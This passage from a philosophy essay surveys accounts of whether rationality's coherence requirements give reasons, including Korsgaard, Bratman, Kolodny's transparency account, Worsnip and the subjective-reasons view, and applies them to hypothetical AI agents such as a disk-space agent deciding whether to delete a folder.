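Christine Korsgaard argues that coherence is part of being an agent. On her view, an action differs from a twitch because the person as a whole produces it, not just some impulse within her. Someone who resolves to get fit but skips exercise whenever another urge comes along isn't really directing what she does. Taking the means to one's ends is part of directing one's own behaviour. Since we can't avoid acting, Korsgaard thinks, we can't avoid being subject to the requirement to take those means.

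According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposals like this face at least one of two objections. Critics can deny that coherence is always needed for the thing in question, here agency, or that there is always a reason to have that thing.

Agency doesn't always seem to require coherence. The woman who intends to get fit and doesn't intend to exercise is incoherent, but she is still an agent, and still acting when she makes her breakfast. Korsgaard can't say that such incoherence is impossible, because she holds that a genuine requirement must be possible to violate. She can say that agency comes in degrees and that the woman is a defective agent in this part of her life, but then Korsgaard needs to show that the woman has a reason to be a less defective one.

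David Enoch presses this point by imagining a "shmagent", a being that does much of what agents do but lacks whatever is essential to agency, and asking why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can choose between the two, because only an agent can ask the question and weigh the answers. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. Someone forced to play chess forever would know that the aim is checkmate but might see no reason to pursue it. Being unable to stop acting may explain why the standards of agency always apply to us, but it doesn't seem enough to give us a reason to meet them.

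We can infer that Korsgaard's answer would extend to an AI system only if the system as a whole, and not just a process inside it, was the author of what it did.

### Governing oneself

Bratman argues that we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern our own lives. Governing your own life takes more than being an agent. He thinks it also requires attitudes that settle where you stand. If you are means-end incoherent, there is no clear answer to where you stand on the end.

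Brunero describes incoherent people who still have a settled position, which counts against the link between coherence and self-governance. The link looks even weaker for beliefs, since a woman with inconsistent beliefs about the date of a medieval battle seems perfectly able to run her own life. Bratman's argument is strongest for intentions, but even if it succeeds there, a reason to keep one's plans in order doesn't establish a reason to meet every coherence requirement.

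The premise that we have a reason to govern ourselves is also open to doubt. It is not obvious that Ava has any reason to govern herself if doing so means working steadily to end human life. Bratman can consistently say that she has a reason, but that other reasons vastly outweigh it. Many people will find this no easier to accept than the idea that she has a slight reason to intend the killing.

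By inference, an AI system would have Bratman's reason to be coherent only if it had a standpoint that persisted between decisions, could direct its behaviour by that standpoint, and had a reason to do so.

Carl Mildenberger has suggested that coherence matters because it makes us intelligible to other people. This answer faces the same two objections, since we can often make sense of an incoherent friend, and a fugitive may have excellent reasons to be hard to understand. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet shown that any answer of this kind avoids both objections.

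### Whether the question rests on a mistake

Perhaps these answers fail because it is a mistake to look outside rationality for a reason to be coherent. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that moral philosophers made a mistake when they asked for a reason to be moral. If you borrowed money, you should pay it back because you borrowed it. People may also trust you more if you pay, but that is a different reason, and you would still owe the money without it. Nicholas Southwood and Hussain both argue that asking "Why be rational?" involves a similar mistake. Coherence could give us reasons even though nothing outside rationality explains why.

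Broome also compares rationality with morality. He thinks moral requirements surely give reasons, though it is notoriously hard to explain why, and the same may be true of rational requirements. He therefore stays agnostic about whether rationality gives reasons. Critics find the analogy weaker. Brunero denies that the authority of coherence is self-evident in the way Prichard took the authority of morality to be. Kolodny objects that aiming at coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic.

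Levy identifies another difference. In Prichard's example, the requirement to repay debts includes the reason for repaying, which is that you borrowed the money. On a narrow-scope view, the matching reason to intend the means would be that you intend the end and believe the means to be necessary. But this kind of reason leads to bootstrapping. On a wide-scope view, the requirement applies whatever attitudes you have, so it isn't clear what could correspond to having borrowed the money.

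Broome makes a similar complaint about the theory that attitudes are reasons for other attitudes. On that theory, if you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, those two beliefs are a reason to believe that the snow will melt. Everyone agrees that you would be irrational to hold both beliefs and not draw the conclusion. The dispute is about whether the beliefs also give you a reason to draw it, and the theory simply assumes that they do.

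Southwood tries to explain why rational requirements have authority. He says each of us has a first-personal standpoint made up of our beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and goals, and things can go well or badly from that standpoint. If you intend to read all of Dostoyevsky, then from your standpoint you are required to make the decisions you think will help you do it. On his view, being rational means honouring your own authority over your attitudes. Broome agrees that most rational requirements are relative to a standpoint, but he thinks that saying so only restates the requirements and can't explain why they give reasons.

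Coons and Faraci (2010), in *First-Personal Authority and the Normativity of Rationality*, use Williams's petrol drinker to object to Southwood. Alan intends to drink fine gin now and believes that his only chance is to drink from the glass in front of him, which actually contains petrol. Both attitudes belong to his standpoint, so on Southwood's view his standpoint demands that he drink, even though the petrol would kill him and, from his own point of view, it is good that he stay alive. Southwood can't say that the demand is only apparent, because he holds that the demands of a standpoint are genuine.

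Coons and Faraci think the mistake is to count all of Alan's beliefs as part of what matters to him. He cares about gin, and his belief about the glass is only his best guess at how to get some. Southwood could remove such beliefs from the standpoint, but then its demands would no longer match those of rationality. Suppose a bar called World of Gin serves the best gin in town, but Alan thinks it is a petrol station. Going there would serve what matters to him, but he isn't irrational to stay away.

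Coons and Faraci argue that Southwood isn't entitled to reply that Alan can meet a wide-scope requirement by giving up his belief or his intention instead of drinking. If Alan's belief conflicts with nothing else in his standpoint, he could abandon it only by appealing to something outside the standpoint, and so would fail to honour the standpoint. The requirement then has narrow scope, and the bootstrapping problem returns. Southwood might respond that most people's standpoints include a wish to believe what is true, so changing one's mind can also honour a standpoint. That would give Alan grounds for dropping the belief once he smelled the petrol, but not before.

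Another possibility is that our standpoints matter because we deserve respect. But someone whose goal is to sell himself into slavery would not be respecting himself by taking the means to that goal, so respect would give him no reason to be coherent about it.

On Southwood's account, the authority of coherence comes from an agent's own point of view, so the account would presumably apply to an AI system only if the system had a point of view from which things could matter to it.

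### Reasons of the wrong kind

Even if coherence always brought some benefit, that benefit might be the wrong kind of reason to be coherent. Schmidt, in *Should we respond correctly to our reasons?*, gives the example of a friend who has applied for a job. You don't know who else has applied, so you lack good evidence that your friend will get it. But believing that your friend will get it would make you more supportive. That benefit is a reason of the wrong kind for the belief. If your friend were the best candidate and the selection were fair, those facts would be a reason of the right kind.

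Right-kind reasons bear on whether an attitude is rational by the standards specific to that attitude, which for a belief are standards of evidence. People can readily hold an attitude for such reasons, but it is hard to believe that your friend will get the job because the belief would make you supportive. Right-kind reasons are also usually object-given, meaning that they concern what the attitude is about. For example, the fact that a toxin will make you sick is an object-given reason against intending to drink it. Philosophers dispute each of these criteria.

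Reasons of coherence seem to be wrong-kind reasons. If you believe both that the economy will shrink and that it won't, you can tell that one of your beliefs is false, but not which one. Dropping one would make your beliefs coherent, but that benefit is a fact about your mind, not about the economy. Some philosophers deny that wrong-kind reasons exist. Most of those who accept them agree that they have no bearing on whether an attitude is rational, so it would be surprising if the authority of rational requirements depended on them.

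### Reasons about how to deliberate

Worsnip thinks coherence gives right-kind reasons for ways of deliberating, but not for beliefs or intentions. Way (2022) explains the observation behind this view in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*. People settle whether to believe *p* and whether to believe not-*p* together, rather than as separate questions. Likewise, someone who knows that a means is necessary to an end treats her options as intending both or intending neither. Worsnip thinks she is responding to coherence when she frames her options this way. On his view, the fact that a combination of attitudes is incoherent is a reason to treat it as off limits, and she then chooses among the remaining combinations based on her evidence and other reasons.

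Hussain's view is similar, except that he takes rational requirements themselves to be rules of reasoning. He compares them to the mechanism of a set of scales rather than to the weights people put on the scales. For Worsnip, the requirements ban combinations of attitudes whether or not anyone is reasoning, and only the reasons they provide concern deliberation.

Worsnip can reply to each of Kolodny's grounds. On his proposal, coherence gives no reason for any attitude, so Ava's belief can't create one. Coherence shapes the options before anyone weighs them, which explains why nobody cites it while weighing them. Worsnip also holds, in the spirit of Prichard, that deliberating this way is fitting and that nothing more basic explains why. The first reply, on bootstrapping, may be weaker than it looks, because if Ava can't give up her belief, ruling out incoherent combinations leaves her only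 the option of intending to end human life.

By inference, the proposal applies to an AI system only if the system deliberates (decides what to believe or intend by comparing options) and can rule out some combinations before it compares them.

Brown grants that the view answers Kolodny but objects that it gives up the main reason for thinking coherence matters. We criticise people for having incoherent attitudes, however they came by them. On Hussain's version, a man who absorbed two contradictory beliefs without reasoning isn't irrational, and the surest way to avoid irrationality would be to give up reasoning. On Worsnip's version, the man is irrational, but unless he is deliberating, he hasn't neglected any reason that coherence gives him. Brown also finds it arbitrary to say that coherent deliberation is fitting while denying that coherent attitudes are. If incoherent attitudes make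 so little sense that we should rule them out in advance, that seems an equally good reason not to have them.

Worsnip can reply that criticism doesn't always imply a neglected reason, since we can call a performance clumsy or unfunny just by comparing it with a standard. Way objects that calling a eulogy unfunny, even accurately, isn't a criticism, because there need be no reason for a eulogy to be funny.

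Way also questions whether coherence is what people respond to when they deliberate. Suppose you are wondering whether to attend a conference in Auckland that you would have to fly to. You don't consider attending without flying, and the obvious explanation is that you can't. Nor do you consider believing both that Brazil will win the World Cup and that France will, because they can't both win. In these cases, facts about flights and football seem to explain what Worsnip explains by appeal to facts about coherence. Way admits that it isn't clear how to extend this explanation to every case.

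Way suggests a simpler alternative: the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason against having that combination. This would explain why we criticise people's attitudes as well as their reasoning. A reason against a combination becomes a reason for one particular attitude only given a further principle, such as the ones Raz and Setiya use, and those are disputed. So Brown is too quick to think that any such reason brings bootstrapping back. It is harder to show that reasons against combinations are of the right kind. Worsnip doubts that they are, and Way leaves the question open.

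Schmidt points out that some philosophers, the radical pragmatists, doubt whether right-kind reasons for belief are normative. On their view, evidence for a proposition gives you no normative reason to believe it unless the belief would have practical value. If they are correct, someone who showed that coherence gives right-kind reasons would still have to show that coherence has practical value.

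## The transparency account of rational requirements

Kolodny's transparency account is meant to explain why coherence often seems to give people reasons even if it gives them none. On this account, the pull towards coherence comes from reasons that people already believe they have. Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, credits Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* and T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with making the account prominent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the account to Scanlon only "on one reading" of his later work.

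### Looking through the requirement

Kolodny starts from two requirements, which he calls the core requirements:

- Rationality requires you to have an attitude if you believe that you have conclusive reason to have it.
- Rationality requires you not to have an attitude if you believe that you lack sufficient reason to have it.

A conclusive reason means you ought to have the attitude, while a sufficient reason only makes it permissible. Both requirements have narrow scope. The first includes something very close to the narrow-scope enkratic requirement, because believing you have conclusive reason to intend something is much the same as believing you ought to intend it.

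According to the transparency account, for rationality to require you to do A is just for you to believe that you have conclusive reason to do A. An ordinary narrow-scope view instead treats the requirement as a separate fact, triggered by the belief.

Suppose a man believes that his toothache gives him conclusive reason to see a dentist, but he doesn't intend to see one. His sister tells him he is being irrational, and he feels some pressure to book an appointment. On Kolodny's account, that pressure comes from his own judgement that the toothache is a conclusive reason. His sister has only drawn his attention to it, which is why Hussain calls this the "reminder" theory. The man looks through the requirement to the reasons he takes himself to have. If he is wrong about those reasons, he will feel the same pressure even though he doesn't have them. Kolodny therefore calls rationality "only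 apparently normative".

The transparency account fits Kolodny's grounds for doubting that coherence gives reasons. Ava's belief that she ought to end human life makes it seem to her that she has a reason to intend to do so, but it doesn't give her one. People don't cite coherence when they deliberate because, from their point of view, there are only the reasons themselves to consider. Kolodny also finds it hard to understand how one person could be subject to two independent "oughts", one from reasons and one from rationality, that sometimes conflict. On his account, there is only the "ought" of reasons and people's beliefs about it, which may be false.

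### A requirement that a sceptic about reasons can accept

An error theorist about reasons thinks that nothing is ever a reason for anything and that all claims about what people ought to do are false. She can still agree that etiquette requires guests to write thank-you letters, because she takes this to be a fact about custom. Way thinks she would surely not agree that rationality requires anything of anyone. But if the transparency account is correct, she can agree, because she does not deny that people *believe* they have reasons.

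Way concludes that this account makes rationality non-normative, because it reduces rational requirements to purely psychological facts. He counts this against the account and in favour of its closest rival, the subjective-reasons account, which explains requirements partly by facts about what would be a reason for what. Southwood also complains that the transparency account explains the authority of rationality away instead of vindicating it. Kolodny would accept that description. He set out to explain why rationality seems normative even though he thinks it is not, so an objection would have to show that he fails to explain this appearance.

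### Criticism behind someone's back

Two colleagues of the man with toothache might agree, in his absence, that it is irrational of him not to see a dentist. They aren't reminding him of anything, and they seem to be criticizing him, not just reporting what he believes about his tooth. The transparency account explains why rationality seems to have force for him, but not why it seems to for them.

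Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that Kolodny's account fails to explain why rationality appears normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the point that onlookers seem to presuppose that rationality matters when they recommend an option as rational or criticise someone else's response as irrational. An earlier version of his paper, *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, ends by sketching an alternative on which rationality has a genuine normative role.

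Kolodny's *Reply to Bridges* (2009) addresses the objection that the account leaves an ordinary belief unexplained. When we think it would be irrational of someone not to do A, we believe that this gives him conclusive reason to do A. Kolodny answers that the account was meant to leave this belief unexplained, because the belief is false.

Ava's case gives Kolodny some support. If she believes that she ought to end human life and doesn't intend to, most people will call her irrational, but hardly anyone will think that she therefore has conclusive reason to intend it. So perhaps people hold the belief that Bridges describes less firmly than he suggests. But those who call Ava irrational still think that her attitudes don't fit together as they should. They don't share her view of her reasons, so they can't be calling her irrational because they see those reasons too. Kolodny can say that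 they are mistaken if they think she has a reason to be coherent, but he still needs to explain why they make that mistake, and her own beliefs about her reasons don't seem enough to explain it.

### An open question

Hussain's main objection concerns what people mean by "irrational". Kolodny writes that when we tell someone he ought rationally to have an attitude, we are making a descriptive, psychological claim about him. Hussain replies with a version of the open-question argument, which G. E. Moore made famous in ethics. People grant that something is pleasant and go on to ask whether it is good, and they don't seem confused. Nobody who understood both words could sensibly ask this if "good" simply meant "pleasant".

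In Hussain's example, John intends to wear his blue corduroys today. He thinks he has sufficient reason to wear clothes, but none to wear the corduroys instead of his grey slacks, so he just picks. Someone might say that John believes he lacks sufficient reason for his intention, yet is perfectly rational. Others will reply that if he thinks he has sufficient reason to wear trousers, he thereby thinks he has sufficient reason to wear the corduroys. Kolodny's solution to such cases is that John believes he needs no reason, and so believes, trivially, that he has sufficient reason.

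Hussain argues that the two sides have a real disagreement about John, and he leaves open who is right. If "irrational" meant "has an attitude while believing that he lacks sufficient reason for it", anyone who granted that John was in that position but denied that he was irrational would be misusing the word. Hussain's Muslim friends in Pakistan, many of them scientists and engineers, pose the same problem for this definition. They grant that they lack sufficient reason to believe in God, believe anyway, and mostly deny that they are irrational. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to be misusing the word.

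Kolodny acknowledges that philosophers have repeatedly failed to reduce "ought" to something non-normative, but he thinks reducing the "ought" of rationality to the "ought" of reasons is more promising. Hussain replies that Kolodny doesn't offer this reduction, because a claim that someone *believes* she has a reason is a claim about her psychology, even though her belief is about something normative.

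Way responds to the open-question objection by restating the account as a claim about what rational requirements are, not about what the words mean. People could sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, and their wondering was no evidence that it wasn't. Similarly, it could be an open question whether John is irrational even if this kind of irrationality consists only in a clash between an attitude and a belief about reasons.

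The restatement answers the argument from meaning. Hussain acknowledges that open-question arguments don't refute a reduction outright, but he thinks they show a drawback that the reduction's benefits would have to outweigh. The restatement has a similar drawback. People mean "irrational" as a criticism, so if the only fact behind the criticism is psychological, they regularly claim more than the facts support. Kolodny accepted something like this in his reply to Bridges and can do so again, but he then has to treat much ordinary criticism as mistaken.

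### Incoherence without any view about reasons

The transparency account has more trouble with people who are incoherent but have no relevant beliefs about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can't fly. Ali seems irrational even if we don't know what he thinks about his reasons. So does someone who intends an end but not the means she believes necessary. Hussain adds that young children can be irrational, though few four-year-olds could think that they have sufficient but not conclusive reason to believe that their teacher will be nice tomorrow.

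Incoherent credences are even harder for the account to explain. The woman with credences of 0.6 in *p* and 0.41 in not-*p* may never have considered what credences she has reason to have. If she believes she has conclusive reason for a credence of 0.59 in *p*, she violates the first core requirement, because she lacks a credence that she thinks she has conclusive reason to have. But a woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and the same belief about her reasons would violate it too, so the violation doesn't explain what is wrong with having credences that add up to more than 1.

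In *Why Be Rational?*, Kolodny initially responded that every other genuine requirement either derives from the core requirements or holds only to the extent that it approximates them. Hussain notes that Kolodny admits he hasn't defended this claim. In later work, Kolodny denies that there are any requirements of "formal coherence as such", which he takes to include consistency of belief and means-end coherence, but he keeps the requirements that forbid akrasia.

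He then needs another explanation of what is wrong with Ali. One explanation, which the encyclopedia connects with Kolodny's later work, is that anyone with incoherent attitudes must have failed to respond to reasons. Evidence never sufficiently supports both *p* and not-*p*, so a person who believes both must have at least one belief that her evidence doesn't sufficiently support. On this view, her mistake is holding the unsupported belief, and a separate rule against believing both would add nothing.

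This explanation works less well when reasons permit more than one response. Suppose you may go to the supermarket or stay at home, and your evidence indicates that you can get there only by bike. Your reasons permit you to intend to go and also permit you not to intend to cycle. If you intend to go but don't intend to cycle, you are incoherent, though none of your attitudes is unreasonable on its own. The same may be true of the woman's two credences, in which case her incoherence can't be traced to a single unreasonable attitude.

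### Knowing one's own attitudes

Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* gives an account of incoherence that doesn't depend on beliefs about reasons. On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, any agent who has them is disposed to give up at least one "when conditions of full transparency are met". Under these conditions, the agent knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception or any mental division that keeps them apart. She needn't recognise that they break any requirement. Worsnip lets the set include the absence of an attitude so that the account can cover a missing intention.

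Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you believe that you can do so only by calling her today. You might still not intend to call, perhaps because the conversation will be awkward and you avoid thinking about your intention and your belief at the same time. But if you said that you intended to tell her, could do so only by calling today, and didn't intend to call, people would think you were joking. If you were sincere, Worsnip says, you wouldn't really intend to tell her. You might wish that you would, since you can wish for something while knowing that you are doing nothing to bring it about.

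Distinguishing intentions from wishes in this way may also help Kolodny answer another of Hussain's objections. Hussain wishes he had conclusive reason to believe he will get tenure. This wish doesn't make it rational for him to believe he will get tenure, but the transparency account implies that believing he had such a reason would. Kolodny therefore has to say how a belief differs from a wish. Hussain suspects Kolodny can do this only by saying that different rational requirements govern them, which would leave some requirements unexplained. But if dispositions distinguish intentions from wishes, they might also distinguish beliefs from wishes.

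Worsnip's account applies to preferences as well as beliefs and intentions. A philosopher deciding how to spend his Saturday might prefer working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on his article. He can easily have all three preferences if he considers the options only two at a time. On Worsnip's account, they are incoherent if anyone who had all three and knew it would be disposed to give one up because of what preferences are, rather than because of something peculiar to that person.

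The woman's credences remain a difficult case. Worsnip treats it as an open question whether probabilistic coherence is a genuine requirement. A person who is poor at arithmetic might know that she has credences of 0.6 and 0.41 and feel no inclination to change either. To count her as incoherent, Worsnip would have to show that she is disposed to change at least one of them anyway, or that states without this disposition aren't really credences.

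Like Kolodny, Worsnip explains coherence in psychological terms, though he takes no firm stand in this paper on whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. He recognises that some philosophers will doubt that facts about which attitudes people can sustain could amount to a requirement. The requirements of Victorian etiquette are real without being normative, but they depend on convention, and the requirements of coherence don't seem to depend on it.

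### The folder, and a system with no view about reasons

The disk-space agent represents deleting the folder as what it ought to do. If this amounts to believing that it has conclusive reason to do so, on the transparency account rationality requires it to intend the deletion. As on other narrow-scope views, the requirement is the same in versions A and B. The overlooked log makes no difference as long as the agent's belief about its reasons stays the same, because the requirement consists in that belief.

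Way finds it implausible that an irrational belief could make an act rationally required, which counts against the account's treatment of version B. Kolodny can reply that the requirement is harmless because it is only a fact about how things seem to the agent, gives the agent no reason to delete anything, and disappears if the agent reads the log and changes its view. This reply is consistent, but it means that a developer who learned that rationality required the deletion would learn only what the agent believed about its reasons.

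A simpler system might represent files, free space and ways to create it, but have no states about reasons or what it ought to do. Suppose it intends to free 50 gigabytes, represents deleting the folder as the only way to do so, and doesn't intend to delete it. Its credence that the folder holds only temporary files is 0.97, and its credence that the folder doesn't is 0.10. A person with these attitudes would be means-end incoherent, and their credences would also be incoherent because they add up to 1.07 rather than 1. Yet on the transparency account, rationality requires nothing of the system, because it has no beliefs about reasons.

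A defender might answer that the system treats file names as reasons when it uses them to decide what a folder contains. But Hussain argues that being able to assess reasons isn't enough to grasp the concepts of sufficient and conclusive reason, which the core requirements involve. If the defender drops the demand that a system grasp these concepts, the account will cover many more systems, but it will no longer be clear that they *believe* anything about reasons.

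Worsnip's account could count the simpler system as incoherent if it has genuine beliefs and intentions. The test is what the system would do if it knew that it had them. If it kept its end, its view of the means and its lack of intention to take the means while fully aware of all three, Worsnip's treatment of the phone call suggests that it never really intended the end.

### Three uses of "transparency"

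Kolodny and Worsnip mean different things by "transparency", and in discussions of AI the word often has a third meaning, for which "legibility" is a clearer term.

| Use | Who looks | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| The transparency account | The agent | The reasons it believes it has |
| Worsnip's full transparency | The agent | Its own attitudes |
| Legibility | Outsiders, such as developers | The content of the system's internal states |

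An agent can have a belief about its reasons, self-knowledge, or legibility to its developers without having the other two. Developers might be able to read the state that represents deletion as what the disk-space agent ought to do, even though the agent doesn't know it is in that state. Or the agent might know all its own attitudes while its developers can't read any of them. The transparency account requires only that the agent have the belief about its reasons, not that the agent know it has the belief or that developers be able to read it. If developers can't read that belief, they may be unable to tell whether rationality requires the agent to delete the folder.

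## The subjective-reasons account of rational requirements

Derek Parfit, Mark Schroeder and Jonathan Way have defended the subjective-reasons account, also called the apparent-reasons account. It holds that what rationality requires of you depends on the reasons you would have if your beliefs were true, whether or not you ever think about reasons. The account therefore covers Williams's gin drinker, who believes that his glass holds gin and tonic, even if he has no beliefs about his reasons. The transparency account implies that rationality requires nothing of him if he has no such beliefs.

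### If your beliefs were true

Way gives a simple version, on which a rational requirement to do A consists in the fact that you would have conclusive reason to do A if your beliefs were true. "Doing A" can include forming an attitude.

In *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, Kiesewetter (2012) discusses Parfit's example of a poisonous snake. You believe that you can save your life only by running away, but in fact you will survive only if you stand still. Parfit says that you ought rationally to run, although you have no reason to run and a decisive reason not to.

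The gin drinker's case works the same way. Schroeder (2008), in *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons*, calls him Bernie and assumes that a gin and tonic would be exactly right for him.

1. Bernie believes that his glass contains gin and tonic.
2. If it did, he would have conclusive reason to take a sip.
3. So rationality requires him to take a sip.
4. The glass contains petrol, so he has no reason to take a sip and a strong reason not to.

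Schroeder distinguishes two kinds of "ought". Bernie subjectively ought to take a sip, but objectively ought not to. A friend who knew about the petrol would advise Bernie according to the objective "ought", but we mostly praise and blame people according to the subjective one.

In line 2, Schroeder means that gin in the glass is the kind of fact that would make it true that Bernie ought to take a sip. He is not predicting what would have happened if the glass had held gin. Perhaps Bernie would have been holding gin only if he had also promised to give up drink, in which case he ought not to sip it.

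### The two accounts side by side

Both accounts develop the thought that rationality requires what you have reason to do relative to your beliefs.

| | Transparency account | Simple subjective-reasons account |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality requires you to do A when | You believe that you have conclusive reason to do A | You have beliefs that, if true, would give you conclusive reason to do A |
| What the requirement consists in | Facts about your mind | Facts about your mind and about what would be a reason for what |
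| A man believes he has conclusive reason to see a dentist | Rationality requires him to see one | Rationality requires him to see one |
| Bernie has no beliefs about reasons | Rationality requires nothing | Rationality requires him to take a sip |
| Does the requirement itself give a reason? | No | No |

The accounts agree about the dentist because anyone who believes he has conclusive reason to do A would have that reason if the belief were true. The simple subjective-reasons account therefore includes every requirement of the transparency account and adds others.

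These additions cover some people whom the transparency account leaves out. Parfit, quoted in Sylvan's *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* (2015), points out that young children respond rationally to some reasons before they have the concept of a reason. Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, need not have that concept either. If both beliefs were true, he would have conclusive reason to believe that he can fly, so he goes against his subjective reasons when he believes that he can't.

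### Normative without giving reasons

Kolodny and Broome asked whether we have any reason to do as rationality requires. Way holds that rationality could still be normative even if we have no such reason.

He starts from the popular idea that reasons are the basic normative facts and explain all the others. For example, you ought to rest if you have more reason to rest than not to, and a holiday is good if there is reason to value it. On this approach, rationality is normative if facts about reasons explain its requirements. The subjective-reasons account meets this condition. On this account, rationality requires Bernie to take a sip partly because he would have a reason to if his glass contained gin. That can be true even though he has no reason to drink what the glass actually contains.

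The transparency account doesn't meet the condition, because it explains requirements by beliefs about reasons, not by reasons themselves. Similarly, someone's belief in ghosts may explain why she sleeps with the light on, even if there are no ghosts.

An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is ever a reason for anything, can accept rational requirements on the transparency account. On the subjective-reasons account, she could accept that rationality requires Bernie to take a sip only if she agreed that gin in his glass would be a reason to do so, which she denies. Rationality therefore passes Way's test for being normative on the subjective-reasons account but not on the transparency account.

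### Rationally held beliefs

The enkratic requirement is a problem for this argument. Suppose Ava believes that she has conclusive reason to end human life. If her belief were true, she would have conclusive reason to do so. The error theorist can agree, just as an atheist can agree that if the belief that God exists were true, God would exist. On the simple account, the error theorist can therefore accept that rationality requires Ava to act on her belief, so by Way's own test, this requirement isn't normative.

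Way doubts that an irrational belief can make an act rationally required, so he rejects the requirement in this form. He also rejects the simple account, because it implies this requirement. He suggests a narrower requirement, on which rationality requires you to do A if you *rationally* believe that you have conclusive reason to do A.

The error theorist can't accept the narrower requirement so easily. Whether a belief is rational depends on whether your other mental states support or undermine it. A man might rationally believe he ought to see a dentist because he believes his tooth has hurt for a week. To explain why his belief is rational, we have to say that a week of toothache would be a reason for it. But the error theorist denies that there are reasons for beliefs or for actions.

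Way offers this as grounds for optimism rather than a finished account, and the repair has a drawback. If Ava's belief is irrational, the narrower requirement doesn't apply to her, with the welcome result that rationality no longer requires her to intend something terrible. But the requirement also can't explain why it seems incoherent for her to believe that she ought to end human life while not intending to. A defender could add a wide-scope ban on that combination, but would then have to say whether facts about reasons explain the ban too.

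### Why the means are compulsory

Means-end coherence poses another difficulty for the account because it begins with an intention, and intentions aren't true or false. Schroeder imagines Zach, who intends to hire an assassin to murder his wife and believes he can't hire one without paying. If Zach thinks this through and still doesn't intend to pay, he is seriously irrational, yet it isn't true that he ought to pay an assassin.

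Schroeder wants to say that Zach only *subjectively* ought to pay. But Zach's belief about the means may well be true. If his subjective "ought" depended on that belief alone, and the belief is true, it would follow that he objectively ought to pay as well. Setiya used this kind of argument against the view.

One might reply that Zach does have an objective reason to pay, but a tiny one. Schroeder has defended other strange-sounding reasons this way, but he thinks the reply fails here. If a subjective reason is only as weighty as the objective reason would be if the beliefs were true, a tiny reason can't explain why Zach's failure is so serious.

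His solution is to find a second belief on which the requirement depends:

1. Zach intends to hire the assassin.
2. Anyone who intends to do something believes that she ought to do it.
3. So Zach believes that he ought to hire the assassin.
4. He also believes that to hire her he must pay her.
5. If you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it.
6. So if both of Zach's beliefs were true, he ought to pay her.
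7. So he subjectively ought to pay her.

Zach is right about the means but wrong that he ought to hire the assassin, so it doesn't follow that he objectively ought to pay. The requirement is strict because the case Zach sees for the end supports any means he thinks necessary just as strongly. A means that would merely help gets less support, in proportion to how much he thinks it would help.

So far, the argument shows only that Zach subjectively ought to pay, not that he subjectively ought to *intend* to pay. Schroeder applies the same reasoning to the intention. If Zach believes that he won't pay unless he intends to, he subjectively ought to intend to pay. This step gives the right result about side effects. A bomber who intends to destroy a munitions factory may know that he will also destroy the school next door. He need not intend to destroy the school, because he doesn't think that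 its destruction depends on his intending it.

Schroeder doesn't argue for line 2, and some intentions seem to be counterexamples. A shopper choosing between two identical cartons of milk can take the left one without thinking he ought to prefer it. Schroeder answers that choosing a carton gives the shopper a very slight reason to take it, enough to break a tie but not to justify a murder.

Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, gives an argument against even slight reasons of this kind. Suppose a man decides to take a drug because he falsely believes that he has a decisive reason to. If the decision gave him even a slight reason to take it, that reason could outweigh the drug's bad effects when those were slighter still, and his decision would then make his false belief true.

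Cullity's own treatment of ties may give Schroeder a way to avoid this problem. Cullity says that if you choose a holiday in Tasmania over an equally good one in Melbourne, you no longer have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, since you have a decisive reason not to do both. Your choice doesn't add a reason to go to Tasmania. Similarly, the shopper ought to take the left carton because he needs only one and no longer has sufficient reason to take the other.

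Akrasia is a harder problem. Cullity describes a man who believes he has a decisive reason to skip a concert and prepare for a meeting. He decides to go anyway, then is too lazy to book a ticket before the concert sells out. He seems irrational both in deciding to go and in failing to book. Schroeder suggests that an intention might require only a belief that one has adequate reason to act, but this man doesn't believe even that. Another suggestion is that an intention requires "taking it" that one ought to act, which may be more like an appearance than a belief. That could fit this man if going strikes him as the thing to do.

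A weaker version of line 2, requiring only that he believe he has *some* reason to go, wouldn't explain why his laziness looks like a failing. His subjective reason to book would be about as weighty as his subjective reason to go, and he thinks his reason to prepare outweighs his reason to go. The account would then imply that he subjectively ought not to book.

### Envelopes and credences

Schroeder eventually gives up the simple account because of a case from Jacob Ross. Wynn may keep one of three envelopes. She believes that the first contains $200, and that one of the other two contains $300 and the other is empty. She thinks the $300 is equally likely to be in either. It seems rational to take the first envelope, since each of the others is worth only $150 on average. But if her beliefs are true, the best choice is whichever envelope holds the $300, so she has conclusive reason to take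 that one and not the first.

On Schroeder's revised account, beliefs give an agent subjective reasons, and she subjectively ought to do what those reasons favour on balance. Wynn's belief that the first envelope holds $200 gives her a subjective reason to take it. Her beliefs that the second and third are each 50% likely to hold $300 give her weaker reasons to take those, so she subjectively ought to take the first. The revision also helps if Bernie believes both that his glass holds gin and that he ought not to drink from it. The simple account implies that he subjectively ought to take a sip and subjectively ought not to, whereas on the revised account he has competing reasons.

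Incoherent credences are still a problem for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is much harder to see how a person with such credences goes against the reasons she would have if her beliefs were true. A credence of 0.6 isn't true or false. We could treat a woman with credences of 0.6 in *p* and 0.41 in not-*p* as believing that *p* is 60% likely and not-*p* is 41% likely. But these beliefs can't both be true, so it is unclear what reasons she would have if they were.

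It helps a little to consider her beliefs separately. If *p* were 60% likely, she would have conclusive reason for a credence of 0.4 in not-*p*. If not-*p* were 41% likely, she would have conclusive reason for a credence of 0.59 in *p*. So she has a subjective reason to change each credence. But if she acted on both reasons, her new credences would be

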